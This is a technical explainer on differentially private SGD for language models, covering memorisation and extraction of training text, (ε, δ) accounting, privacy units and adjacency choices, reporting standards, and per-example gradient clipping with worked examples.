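# DP-SGD for training generative sequence models: gradient clipping, Gaussian noise and Rényi privacy accounting

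## Memorised training text and the promise of differential privacy

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, trains a machine-learning model under a proven limit on how much any one training record can change the result. Unlike ordinary training, it caps the influence of each training example on each update of the model and adds random noise to the update. A running calculation converts the amount of noise and the number of updates into a guarantee with two numbers, ε and δ. Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016) gave the method its present form in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* and tested it on small image classifiers. Developers of language models have since adopted it because these models can reproduce passages of their training text, including phone numbers and e-mail addresses.

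### How a sequence model learns from text

A generative sequence model predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. In a language model, the items are tokens, such as words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. Given a run of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that appear in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. To generate text, a program uses the model's probabilities to pick the next token, appends it to the run and repeats.

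Training sets the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine those probabilities. The developer cuts the training text into sequences and computes a loss for each token, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token given the ones before it. The loss is about 0.11 if the model gave the token probability 0.9, and about 2.30 if it gave 0.1. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry measures how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Moving the parameters a small step in the opposite direction therefore lowers the loss.

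Computing the gradient over all the training data before every step would take far too long, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a random batch of sequences, averages their gradients, takes one step, and then draws another batch. With 100,000 sequences and batches of 500, one pass through the data, called an epoch, takes 200 steps. Developers often run several epochs when they fine-tune an existing model, which means continuing its training on a smaller, more specialised dataset.

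This procedure does not distinguish knowledge of English from knowledge of one person's phone number. Suppose that a sequence contains a ten-digit number, with one token per digit. A model that has learned only what phone numbers look like gives each digit a probability of about one in ten, so the number adds about 23 nats to the sequence's total loss. If the digits cannot be predicted from the rest of the text, the model can reduce that loss only by memorising them. The gradient from this sequence therefore favours memorisation, and there is no reason to expect the gradients from other sequences to oppose it. Each further epoch, and each further copy of the number in the data, pushes the model towards memorisation again.

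In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed this process in models of 70 million to about a billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on clinical cases, invented job-application files and student essays containing personal details. In their interpretation, a model first learns what the records share and only then, if training continues, fits what is peculiar to each one. Memorisation of the sensitive passages kept rising after the loss on text held out of training had reached its minimum, and levelled off at roughly ten times that epoch.

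In one of their experiments, each applicant's file contained the inputs to a hidden rule that computed a "portal number". When the rule was easy, the model learned it within a few epochs, and the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss had memorised almost nothing. When the rule was too hard to find, the model tied each number to the applicant's name and identifier. Stopping training at the minimum held-out loss removes much of the memorisation, but it helps least with rare, unpredictable strings inside otherwise ordinary text, which is what personal data mostly looks like.

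### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A model has memorised a text if it gives that text unusually high probability because the text was in its training data. Measuring this requires a comparison with text the model never trained on, since a good model predicts plenty of that too. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a language model with a public training corpus, on Wikipedia passages. The model reproduced ten-token continuations from outside its training data about 24% as often as continuations from inside it, so around a quarter of the apparent memorisation at that length was due to predictability alone. Longer passages give clearer evidence, because even a model that gave every token a probability of 0.9 would produce a particular fifty-token continuation only about 0.5% of the time.

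A probability that is high in this relative sense can still be tiny in absolute terms. Cooper and colleagues calculated that, for some books and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a probability of 10⁻²⁷ for a fifty-token passage was already higher than predictability could explain. Such a passage counts as memorised, even though sampling from the model will practically never produce it.

Extraction is the narrower event in which someone gets the model to output memorised text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorised most books. Among the exceptions, Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly perfect copy of all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when given only its opening words.

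Famous novels appear many times in web-scale training data, so they are a poor guide to what happens to a private record. Better evidence comes from *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026). Noor, Lyu and Jiang planted 800 artificial e-mail addresses and phone numbers, known as canaries, in a fine-tuning set, each between one and 50 times. They then prompted each fine-tuned model with the text that preceded a canary and checked whether the canary appeared in the output. LLaMA-3.2-1B reproduced 16.4% of the canaries that occurred five times, 64.4% of those that occurred ten times and 94.7% of those that occurred twenty times. Gemma-3-1B, a model of similar size from Google, reproduced almost none of the canaries that occurred ten times or fewer, but 61.7% of those that occurred fifty times.

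Each frequency had its own canaries, so some groups might have been easier to learn. The team checked this by training a third model, Gemma-2-2B, with the same 50 canaries at rising frequencies. Repetition itself increased extraction, from zero at one copy to 36% at five and 98% at fifty.

A membership inference attack tries only to determine whether a given record was in the training data. It usually relies on the model's loss, which tends to be lower on text from the training data. A successful attack can do harm even if it reveals none of the record's text. For instance, if everyone in the dataset is a patient at the same clinic, learning that someone's record is included reveals that they are a patient there.

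A membership score usually does not show which records an attacker could extract. In a broader set of runs, Noor and colleagues found that one recent membership attack separated canaries in the training data from unseen ones with a score above 0.96 for several models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they used the same attack to predict which canaries would appear in the model's text, it scored 0.544. Che (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, constructed the opposite failure, in which models with a billion parameters or more output a secret word for word after a single trigger prompt, but the standard loss-based audits did not flag them.

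### The (ε, δ) guarantee

Early stopping and removing duplicates reduce leakage, but unlike differential privacy, they provide no guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried yet. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006 for releasing statistics from databases, and it also applies to training if the whole trained model counts as the released output.

Call two datasets D and D′ adjacent if they differ in one record, for instance because D contains a sequence that D′ lacks. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of adjacent datasets and every set S of possible outcomes,

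Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probability is over the randomness of the training run, such as the choice of batches and the added noise. S can be any set of outcomes, such as all the models that complete "Jane's number is" with the right digits. The bound means that anything someone might observe about the trained model is nearly as likely without the record as with it. The factor e^ε limits how much the two probabilities can differ, and δ is a small extra allowance. D and D′ can be swapped, so the bound holds in both directions.

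Suppose that ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, and that training without Jane's record would produce a model that prints her number in one run out of 1,000. With her record in the data, the probability is at most e × 0.001 + 0.000001, or about 0.0027. The inequality also holds with the two datasets swapped, so the probability is at least (0.001 − 0.000001)/e, or about 0.00037. Someone who sees the model print the number therefore learns rather little about whether Jane's record was in the data.

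The bound is relative. If Jane's number also appears on a hundred other pages of the training set, the model may print it in most runs with or without her record, and the guarantee still holds. Che proves a general version of this for extraction, showing that the upper limit differential privacy places on an attacker's chance of success rises with the chance of guessing the secret without the record.

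A procedure that picks one of a million records at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Abadi and colleagues therefore advise a δ smaller than one over the number of records.

Ordinary training with a fixed random seed is not differentially private. If removing one record changes the final parameters at all, some outcome has probability 1 with the record and 0 without it, which no finite ε allows. Training must therefore be randomised, and the practical problem is where to add the randomness and how much to use.

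Differential privacy guarantees add up, a property called composition. If one computation on the data is (ε₁, δ₁)-differentially private and a second is (ε₂, δ₂)-differentially private, the two together are (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-differentially private. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares ε to a budget of money that a designer divides among the parts of a system, where a larger share makes one part more accurate and leaves less for the rest. Simple addition gives a valid but loose bound. Ten thousand training steps at ε = 0.01 each would add up to ε = 100, so much of the theory of DP-SGD concerns tighter bounds on the total.

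Post-processing does not weaken the privacy guarantee for the original training data. Users can prompt the model any number of times, compress it or publish its parameters without affecting the guarantee, provided that they do not use that data again.

Protection weakens for groups of records. If a procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private for one record, then for k records together ε becomes kε and δ is multiplied by k·e^((k−1)ε). Two records at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ have a joint guarantee of ε = 2 and δ of about 5.4 × 10⁻⁶. Che shows that this upper bound is not always tight for duplicated records. When δ = 0, the most that k copies can add to memorisation is strictly less than the kε rule gives.

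Noor and colleagues also trained their four models with DP-SGD at ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and extracted 0 of 9,600 planted canaries, even among those that occurred fifty times. However, the guarantee at ε = 5 covers only one training example. For fifty copies of the same phone number, the group rule gives ε = 250, and e^250 is a number with 109 digits, so the bound excludes nothing. The zero is an empirical result for these models under the attacks the team tried, which were taking the model's most likely answer and drawing ten random samples per canary. Extraction may also have failed partly because the models had learned less overall. The accuracy of LLaMA-3.2-1B on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another dropped from 79% to 47%. Whoever runs the training has to decide what counts as one record.

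### Why the noise goes into the training

Abadi and colleagues rejected the obvious way to make a model private, which is to train it normally and add noise to the finished parameters. To hide one record, the noise has to be about as large as the biggest change that any one record could cause. That change is easy to work out for a simple statistic. For example, if each person contributes a number between 0 and 100 to a sum, no single person can move the sum by more than 100. In general, nobody has a useful bound for the parameters of a neural network. One extra example alters an early step, so every later gradient is computed from slightly different parameters, and the difference may fade or grow over thousands of steps. Abadi and colleagues judged that noise large enough for the worst case would destroy the model's usefulness.

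DP-SGD limits the influence of each example at every training step, where a bound is easy to enforce. At each step, the program draws a random batch and computes the gradient of every example separately. It scales down any gradient longer than a fixed length C, the clipping norm, so that no example can move the sum by more than C. It then adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C, divides by the batch size and takes an ordinary gradient step with the result. A procedure called a privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss from each step and reports the total ε and δ at the end.

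Each noisy step of DP-SGD is differentially private by itself, and composition covers the whole series of steps. The final parameters depend on the private data only through those steps, so post-processing extends the guarantee to them. The guarantee therefore holds even against the attacker Abadi and colleagues assume, who knows the training procedure, has the model's parameters and may control all of the training data except the protected record.

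Earlier researchers had trained models with noisy gradients, and the main advance of 2016 was in the privacy accounting. In one example, each record had a 1% chance of entering any given batch, the noise had a standard deviation of 4 times the clipping norm C, and training ran for 10,000 steps. The best earlier composition theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34 at δ = 10⁻⁵, while the new accountant gave ε ≈ 1.26 for the same run.

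Language models followed within a year or so. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) trained a model to predict the next word on a phone keyboard, where one person may type thousands of examples. Protecting each example and then relying on the group rule would have weakened the privacy guarantee far too much, so they clipped each user's combined update and added noise. On a public dataset with 763,430 users, they reached ε = 4.6 at δ = 10⁻⁹ and predicted the next word correctly about 17.5% of the time, the same as without privacy. Private training took roughly 60 times as much computation, mainly because each round used 5,000 users on average, compared with 100 in ordinary training.

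Their model was a recurrent network, a type that transformers have since largely replaced. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer with a billion parameters that Google trained entirely with DP-SGD, and reports ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The team prompted the model with the beginnings of about a million training passages and detected no memorisation, while every Gemma model that Google had trained without differential privacy showed some. On standard benchmarks VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. Its guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, whereas the guarantee for keyboard users covers everything that one person wrote.

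## Choosing what counts as one record and how strong the guarantee should be

The guarantees for VaultGemma and the keyboard model have different privacy units. A privacy unit is the piece of data that a guarantee protects as a whole. The developer chooses the unit, the adjacency notion, δ and the target ε before training. Accounting software will return a reasonable-looking ε for almost any unit, so a reader cannot tell from ε alone whether the guarantee covers a paragraph or all of a person's correspondence.

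*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft published in December 2023 by the US standards agency NIST, describes the unit of privacy as in many ways more important to real-world privacy than ε. In its example, one customer buys 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes in the October sales record. If the unit is a single transaction, the guarantee hides a difference of only one latte. An attacker who knows everyone else's purchases might still work out whether this customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. Someone who wrote 600 of the e-mails used to train a model is in much the same position if the unit is one e-mail.

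### Sequence, document or user

The sequence is the easiest unit to implement, because DP-SGD already clips one gradient per sequence. It works well when each person contributes one short text, but less well for a 3,000-token medical history, which is split across three sequences of 1,024 tokens. With ε = 2 per sequence, the group rule gives the whole history a weaker guarantee of ε = 6.

To protect whole documents, the developer can truncate each one to a single sequence or treat all its sequences as a group. In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) grouped the records in BookSum, a collection of book summaries, by book because the dataset does not name the books' authors. Its 9,600 training records come from about 184 books, with up to 266 from a single book.

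A document-level guarantee still leaves a prolific writer exposed. User-level privacy protects such writers by defining adjacent datasets as ones that differ in everything one person contributed, but it doesn't cover what others wrote about that person. For the Enron corpus, a large collection of one company's e-mails, Chua and colleagues treated each sender as one unit. If forty colleagues discuss an employee in their messages, the guarantee for that employee covers only the messages the employee sent.

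A dataset also contains fewer units when each unit is larger. The Enron training set has 240,173 records but only about 18,000 senders. A batch of 1,000 records contains 0.4% of all records, whereas a batch of 1,000 senders contains about 5.5% of all senders. Each sender is therefore sampled far more often than a single record would be, so reaching the same ε requires more noise.

### VaultGemma's sequences

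VaultGemma's data pipeline shows how much a training sequence can differ from what a person would recognise as a record. The team drew documents from many source datasets, weighting some sources more heavily than others. The same document could enter the mixture up to seven times, though for most sources it entered fewer than three times. The team then packed the documents into sequences of 1,024 tokens, combining several short documents in one sequence and splitting long ones across several. The guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 applies to these packed sequences, and *VaultGemma* states that repeated sequences count as separate units.

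A 5,000-token article therefore occupies at least five sequences. If the sampler drew it seven times, its text appears in at least 35 units. Even a short note that fits in one sequence has a group guarantee of only ε = 14 after seven draws, and e^14 is about 1.2 million.

Removing one document before packing could also shift all the documents after it and change the contents of many later sequences. The guarantee covers a change to one packed sequence, so it does not translate directly into a guarantee for one web page, however short.

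Treating each sequence as one record is defensible for this dataset. Nobody has a reliable list of who wrote its 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles, so a user-level guarantee was hardly feasible. A hospital or mail provider knows whose text it holds, so sequence-level records are difficult to justify there except as a convenience.

### Protecting everything one person contributed

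There are two established ways to get a user-level guarantee from DP-SGD. They differ in whether the program samples examples or users.

With example-level sampling, the developer keeps at most k records per person, runs DP-SGD on what remains and converts the guarantee from one record to k. If the goal is ε = 8 per person with k = 10, the general group privacy rule requires ε = 0.8 per record and a per-record δ about 2,400 times smaller than the per-person δ. These requirements are stricter than DP-SGD needs, because the rule has to hold for every possible algorithm and so doesn't account for how rarely a random batch contains many of one person's ten records.

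*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) derives a provably tight accountant for this case. *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025), a later account of the work, reports that earlier calculations had called for orders of magnitude more noise than necessary. With the new accountant, ε grows almost linearly with the cap k, rather than exponentially as it did under the earlier calculations.

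With user-level sampling, each step draws a batch of people. For each person, the program averages the gradients of several records, clips the average to length C and adds it to the sum. One person can then change the sum by at most C, however many records they have, and the ordinary accounting applies with people in place of records. The keyboard model used a version of this method. Chua and colleagues also tried joining all of a user's records into one long text and drawing a random chunk from it at each step. This worked better than every rule they tried for selecting whole records.

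They compared the two methods by fine-tuning GPT-2 small, a model with 125 million parameters, and measuring perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better). On the Enron e-mails, user-level sampling reached 33.36 and example-level sampling 33.50 at ε = 1, compared with 28.32 and 28.51 at ε = 8. The gaps on BookSum were similarly small, and example-level sampling was ahead by 0.02 at ε = 8. These differences are much smaller than the increase in perplexity caused by user-level privacy itself, since perplexity on Enron was around 19 without clipping noise.

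Charles and colleagues also found that user-level sampling usually works better, on posts from the programming forum StackOverflow and on news articles. Their accounts conflict about strong privacy, however. The 2024 abstract lists strong guarantees among the settings where user-level sampling is significantly better, while the 2025 account lists wanting more privacy as an exception on the news data. A developer aiming for a small ε should probably try both, ideally on public data with a similar number of records per person.

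The cap on records per user matters, even though the methods differ little. A low cap discards text, and a high one requires more noise. For example-level sampling, Ganesh and Charles recommend the median number of records per user. On Enron the median is 2, and of the caps Chua and colleagues tried there, 2 was the worst at every ε. Five records per sender worked best at ε = 1 and ten at ε = 8. The median is a reasonable starting point, but a poor one when half the users have only one or two records and one has 5,049.

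Some theoretical methods are designed to reduce the noise when different users' average gradients lie close together. Chua and colleagues found that one of these methods would help only if the gradients were within about a tenth of C of each other, but in their data the distance was about C.

### Adding, blanking out or replacing a record

Adjacent datasets are commonly defined to differ by one record in one of three ways. Under add/remove adjacency, one dataset has a record that the other lacks. Under zero-out adjacency, which the VaultGemma team used, a blank record with a zero gradient stands in for the real one, which keeps the number of records the same and simplifies the analysis. Under replacement adjacency, a different real record takes its place. Replacement is also called "substitute", "edit" or "bounded DP", and the last two terms appear in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient,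 End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025).

Let g be the clipped gradient of the protected record, so its length is at most C. Adding, removing or blanking out the record moves the batch sum by a distance of at most C. Replacing it with a record whose clipped gradient is g′ changes the sum by g′ − g, which has length 2C if g and g′ both have length C and point in opposite directions. Replacement therefore doubles the sensitivity, which is the largest change the noise has to hide. A full-batch step then needs noise with twice the standard deviation to give the same protection.

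*Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) explains when the choice of adjacency matters. Add/remove adjacency protects the fact that someone's record is in the data. But an attacker may already know that a patient's note is in the training set and want to learn which of two diagnoses it contains. That attacker is comparing two datasets that differ by a replacement. A guarantee of (ε, δ) under add/remove implies only (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) under replacement. VaultGemma's sequence-level guarantee therefore becomes ε = 4 and δ of about 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. This conversion holds for any algorithm, but an accountant that handles replacement directly gives a smaller ε.

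The team then tested whether the difference appears in practice. In the simplest test, they simulated 500 training steps with either a record whose gradient had length C or one with the opposite gradient, and repeated this 25,000 times for each estimate. The measured leakage exceeded the add/remove bound and was close to the replacement bound. When the team fine-tuned the last layer of an image model on 500 pictures, leakage to an attacker who could only insert a crafted picture also exceeded the add/remove bound, provided that each picture entered a large share of the batches. When they trained a small network from scratch, leakage from crafted records stayed within the add/remove bound. Language models are commonly fine-tuned on small private datasets, so the distinction deserves attention there. Most libraries, including the widely used Opacus, compute ε for add/remove.

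### Setting δ against the number of units

δ should stay below 1/N, where N is the number of privacy units, such as records or senders. A procedure that publishes each unit with probability δ exposes Nδ units on average. At δ = 10⁻⁵, that is 2.4 of the 240,173 Enron records or 0.18 of the 18,000 senders, so this δ is too large for record-level privacy but acceptable for sender-level privacy.

*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) describes the common convention as δ = 1/N^c, where N is the number of training records and c is greater than 1. VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ is just outside this convention. Its 13 trillion training tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens, so 1/N is about 7.9 × 10⁻¹¹, slightly below δ.

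DP-SGD with Gaussian noise satisfies a curve of (ε, δ) pairs, and the developer picks one point on it. A nonzero δ here does not mean a small chance of publishing a record outright. Near and Darais give an example of a guarantee that can be stated as either ε = 1.45 at δ = 10⁻² or ε = 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰. Their draft recommends converting at δ = 10⁻⁵ in most cases. This makes results easy to compare, but the value seems large for a dataset of billions of sequences.

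Because developers are free to choose δ, they can lower the advertised ε by raising δ. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* and note that there is no absolute criterion for a negligible δ. Different values of δ also make projects harder to compare. Gomez and colleagues show that a realistic procedure with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

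### Which values of ε count as strong

The NIST draft treats ε ≤ 1 as strong protection in most cases. It calls protection less clear for ε between 1 and 20, where many real deployments lie, because experiments have shown that values near the top of this range do not always protect people meaningfully. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) published the final version in March. According to Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a vendor's summary, the final version warns that values above about 10 may not protect people meaningfully, especially outliers. The summary also lists user-level privacy as the recommended default and the choice of ε as an open research question.

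Large values of ε call for caution because the guarantee depends on e^ε, which is 2.7 at ε = 1 but 22,000 at ε = 10. Recent language-model projects mostly fall between these two values, where it is unclear how much protection the guarantee gives. VaultGemma has ε = 2.0 per sequence, and the keyboard model had ε = 4.6 per user. For somebody who typed thousands of messages, the per-user guarantee is very likely the stronger of the two.

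Some researchers think this reading of ε is too pessimistic. For a published DP-SGD configuration, Gomez and colleagues calculated the largest share of members that any membership attack could identify while wrongly flagging 10% of non-members. The full privacy analysis gives a limit of 61%, while the (ε, δ) pair at δ = 10⁻⁵ alone gives 99.95%. Gomez and colleagues propose reporting the single parameter μ from Gaussian differential privacy instead. It means that detecting a record is no easier than telling whether one draw came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or mean μ, both with standard deviation 1.

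Terada and colleagues make a similar case about the 2020 US Census, whose redistricting data carried ε = 19.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. They calculate that, against an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, the Census guarantee is as strong as pure differential privacy (δ = 0) with ε = 4.25. This protection is stronger than ε = 19.61 suggests, but it is still not strong, because such an attacker could identify up to 70% of the records that are present.

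On balance, user-level ε ≤ 1 is the right target for sensitive text. Values of 2 to 8 are worth having if the developer also tests the model for leakage, but a value above 10 is not reassuring by itself. Custom strongly influences which values developers choose. Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025) note in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* that a few values collected in blogs and spreadsheets have become benchmarks by default. They describe a public registry, with over 30 entries so far, that NIST proposes to host.

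### What a published guarantee must state

Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *We Need a Standard*, asked experts what a description of a differential privacy guarantee should contain and sorted the answers into nine categories, among them the privacy parameters, the unit, the mechanism, its settings and any empirical tests. For DP-SGD on text, an outsider who wants to check the claim needs at least the following:

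- the privacy unit as it stands after preprocessing, including the sequence length, the packing, how often a document can recur and any cap on records per person;
- the adjacency notion;
- ε and δ together, with the number of units in the dataset;
- the noise multiplier, the sampling rate, the number of steps and the way the program actually drew its batches;
- the accountant and its version, so that others can recompute ε at a different δ;
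- the data that the guarantee covers, since private fine-tuning leaves the pretraining data unprotected, and whether the developer ran earlier trials on the same private data.

The VaultGemma team published most of the values needed to recompute ε, including the noise multiplier, the expected batch size and the number of steps, but not the number of sequences. Estimating that number from the total of 13 trillion tokens gives a sampling rate of about one in 24,500. It is unclear whether the total includes the repeated documents, and any error in it carries over into the recomputed ε.

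## Clipping the gradient of each example

Once the developer has chosen the privacy unit, DP-SGD uses the clipping norm C to limit how far one unit can move the model in a single step. The rule is short, but small mistakes in applying it can invalidate the privacy guarantee, and applying it to a large transformer takes some algebra to keep memory use down.

### The formula and the bound it gives

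Let g be the gradient of one example's loss. Its length ‖g‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Clipping replaces g with

clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖).

The gradient keeps its direction, whatever its length.

Suppose that a batch contains n examples and the program adds up their clipped gradients:

S = clip(g₁) + clip(g₂) + … + clip(gₙ).

If example j is removed, the other terms in the sum stay the same, because each gradient depends only on the current parameters and its own example. The new sum is S′ = S − clip(g_j), so the distance between the two sums is ‖clip(g_j)‖, which is at most C.

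The sum of clipped gradients therefore has a sensitivity of C, or 2C under replacement adjacency.

The proof holds the current parameters fixed, although example j may have influenced them in earlier steps. Composition accounts for this influence because it treats the noisy results of earlier steps as known to the attacker. The proof fails if the network mixes examples. Batch normalisation, common in image models, rescales each example using statistics of the whole batch, so removing one example changes the gradients of the others. Transformers normally use layer normalisation, which works within one sequence.

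Here are three gradients of lengths 0.5, 2 and 10 in a model with only two parameters, with C = 1:

| Gradient | Length | Scaling factor | Clipped gradient | Clipped length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 1 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 |
| (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | 0.5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |
| (−6, 8) | 10 | 0.1 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 |

The clipped gradients add up to (0.3, 2.0). Removing the third example changes the sum to (0.9, 1.2), a distance of exactly 1, and removing the first moves it by only 0.5. Without clipping, the sum is (−4.5, 10), and removing the third example moves it by 10. In general, nothing limits how far removing one example can move the unclipped sum. Lee and Kifer (2020), in *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping*, note that a worst-case record could produce a gradient large enough to overflow the computer's number format.

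### Why clipping the batch average is not enough

Many developers also clip gradients in non-private training to keep it stable. Abadi and colleagues remark that clipping after averaging over the batch is usually enough for this purpose.

For privacy, clipping the average gradient is not a substitute for clipping each example's gradient. The average of the three unclipped gradients above has length 3.66, and clipping it gives (−0.41, 0.91). Without the third example, the clipped average is (0.6, 0.8), so that one example moves the result by about 1.02. With per-example clipping and a fixed divisor of 3, it could move the average by at most 0.33.

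If only the average gradient is clipped to length C, a single extreme example can change the result by up to 2C, whatever the batch size B, because two clipped averages can point in opposite directions. Clipping each example's gradient before averaging limits the change to C/B, so the gap between the two methods widens as B grows. In a batch of 1,000, noise scaled to C/B is 2,000 times too small for a clipped average.

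*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) tested the mistake of clipping after averaging on an image classifier by planting an artificial gradient and checking whether an attacker could detect it. The code was supposed to give ε = 1.27 for one step, but the audit showed that the true ε was above 35.

To save memory, some programs split a batch into small groups, average the gradients within each group and clip the averages. One example can then reverse the direction of its group's average, so the sensitivity is 2C. If the privacy accounting still assumes C, the effective noise multiplier is half the stated one, an error that *DP-Auditorium* (2023) describes as frequent.

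The other version comes from dividing by the batch size B twice. Training software usually returns the gradient of the average loss, so each example's share already contains a factor of 1/B. If the program clips these shares to C and then adds noise scaled to C/B, the noise is too small by a factor of B. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) traced the leak in one published method to a mistake of this kind. It recommends a quick check that the batch gradient, before noise is added, is never longer than B · s, where s is the sensitivity the code assumes for that gradient.

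Clipping without noise gives no protection, even when it is done correctly. *Tight Auditing* trained 2,000 image classifiers with clipping alone, half of them with a planted picture in the training data, and then compared the models' losses on that picture. The audit gave a lower bound on ε of 23.4 at C = 0.1 and 41.0 at C = 10, where the highest bound possible with 2,000 models is 44.0.

### One gradient for a whole sequence

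A language model's loss on a sequence is the sum or average of the losses on its tokens, so the gradient of the sequence is the sum or average of the token gradients. DP-SGD clips this combined gradient once.

Clipping limits the gradient of a whole sequence to length C, so a phone number shares that limit with the text around it. Suppose the digits contribute a gradient component of length 3 and the rest of the sequence contributes a perpendicular component of length 4. The whole gradient has length 5, so with C = 1 clipping divides it by five and the digits contribute 0.6. If the digits were the entire sequence, they would contribute 1. Padding a secret with ordinary text can reduce its effect on the model, but the privacy guarantee relies only on the limit of C for the sequence.

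If the sequence is the privacy unit, clipping each token's gradient separately to norm C would be a mistake, because a sequence of 1,024 tokens could then change the summed gradient by as much as 1,024C.

When copying a value of C from another configuration, it also matters whether the code sums or averages token losses. For a 500-token sequence, the gradient of the summed loss has 500 times the norm of the gradient of the averaged loss. The privacy guarantee holds either way, but a C that suits summed losses may clip nothing when losses are averaged.

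### Choosing C

The noise in each step is proportional to C, so lowering C reduces the noise, but it also distorts the gradient. In the example with three gradients, the clipped sum points about 33 degrees away from the true one, because clipping shrinks the longest gradient to a tenth of its length. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients over the course of training. That median is computed from the private data, so the developer should estimate it on similar public data or count it against the privacy budget.

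A much smaller C seems to work better for fine-tuning language models. In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) got their best models with a C so small that it clipped almost every gradient throughout training. They used C = 0.1 for nearly all their experiments.

When every example's gradient is longer than C, clipping turns each one into C times a vector of length 1. The noise is also C times a random vector whose distribution doesn't depend on C, so C scales the whole update, as the learning rate does. With plain SGD, halving C and doubling the learning rate leaves the update unchanged. Adam, the optimiser that most language-model developers use, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so C nearly cancels without any change to the learning rate.

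*Automatic Clipping* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) builds on this by removing the threshold, so the developer has one fewer setting to tune. It scales every gradient g, long or short, to a length of about 1 by computing g/(‖g‖ + r), where r is a small constant. The scaled length is always below 1, so the sensitivity is 1.

The drawback is that this gives short gradients too much weight. With r = 0.01, a gradient of length 0.05 is rescaled to length 0.83, and one of length 10 to 0.999. An example that the model has already learned thus counts for almost as much as one it gets badly wrong. *Differentially Private Learning with Per-Sample Adaptive Clipping* (2022) proposes a different weight to correct this. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) gives the rule as dividing the gradient g by ‖g‖ + r/(‖g‖ + r). With the same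 r, the short gradient is rescaled to length 0.23 and the long one to almost exactly 1.

*On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (2024) notes that clipping bias can also prevent clipped SGD with a constant threshold C from converging to the optimum. Increasing C would reduce the bias, and *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* (Vatan Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing high-probability convergence proofs typically require C to grow with the number of steps. Under differential privacy, however, the noise would grow with C.

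Each layer can also have its own threshold. If a model has m layers and each gets C/√m, the squared lengths add up to at most m · C²/m = C², so the sensitivity of the whole gradient is still C. With 16 layers and C = 1, each layer gets 0.25. The program can clip a layer as soon as it has computed that layer's gradient length, without waiting for the others. With equal thresholds, however, a layer with short gradients stays far below its threshold while another layer loses most of its signal. To address this in one image model, Abadi and colleagues gave the output layer a threshold twice as high as the others, because its gradients were roughly twice as long.

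Adaptive methods change C during training. The best-known one, from Andrew and colleagues (2021), moves C towards a chosen quantile of the gradient lengths, such as the median, and uses a little extra privacy budget to estimate that quantile. *DC-SGD* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates a histogram of the lengths with differential privacy and sets C from it. Neither approach removes the bias. *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* proves that quantile clipping has the same kind of convergence problem as a constant threshold. An adaptive C can also affect some groups in the data more than others, so *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) proposes restricting its range.

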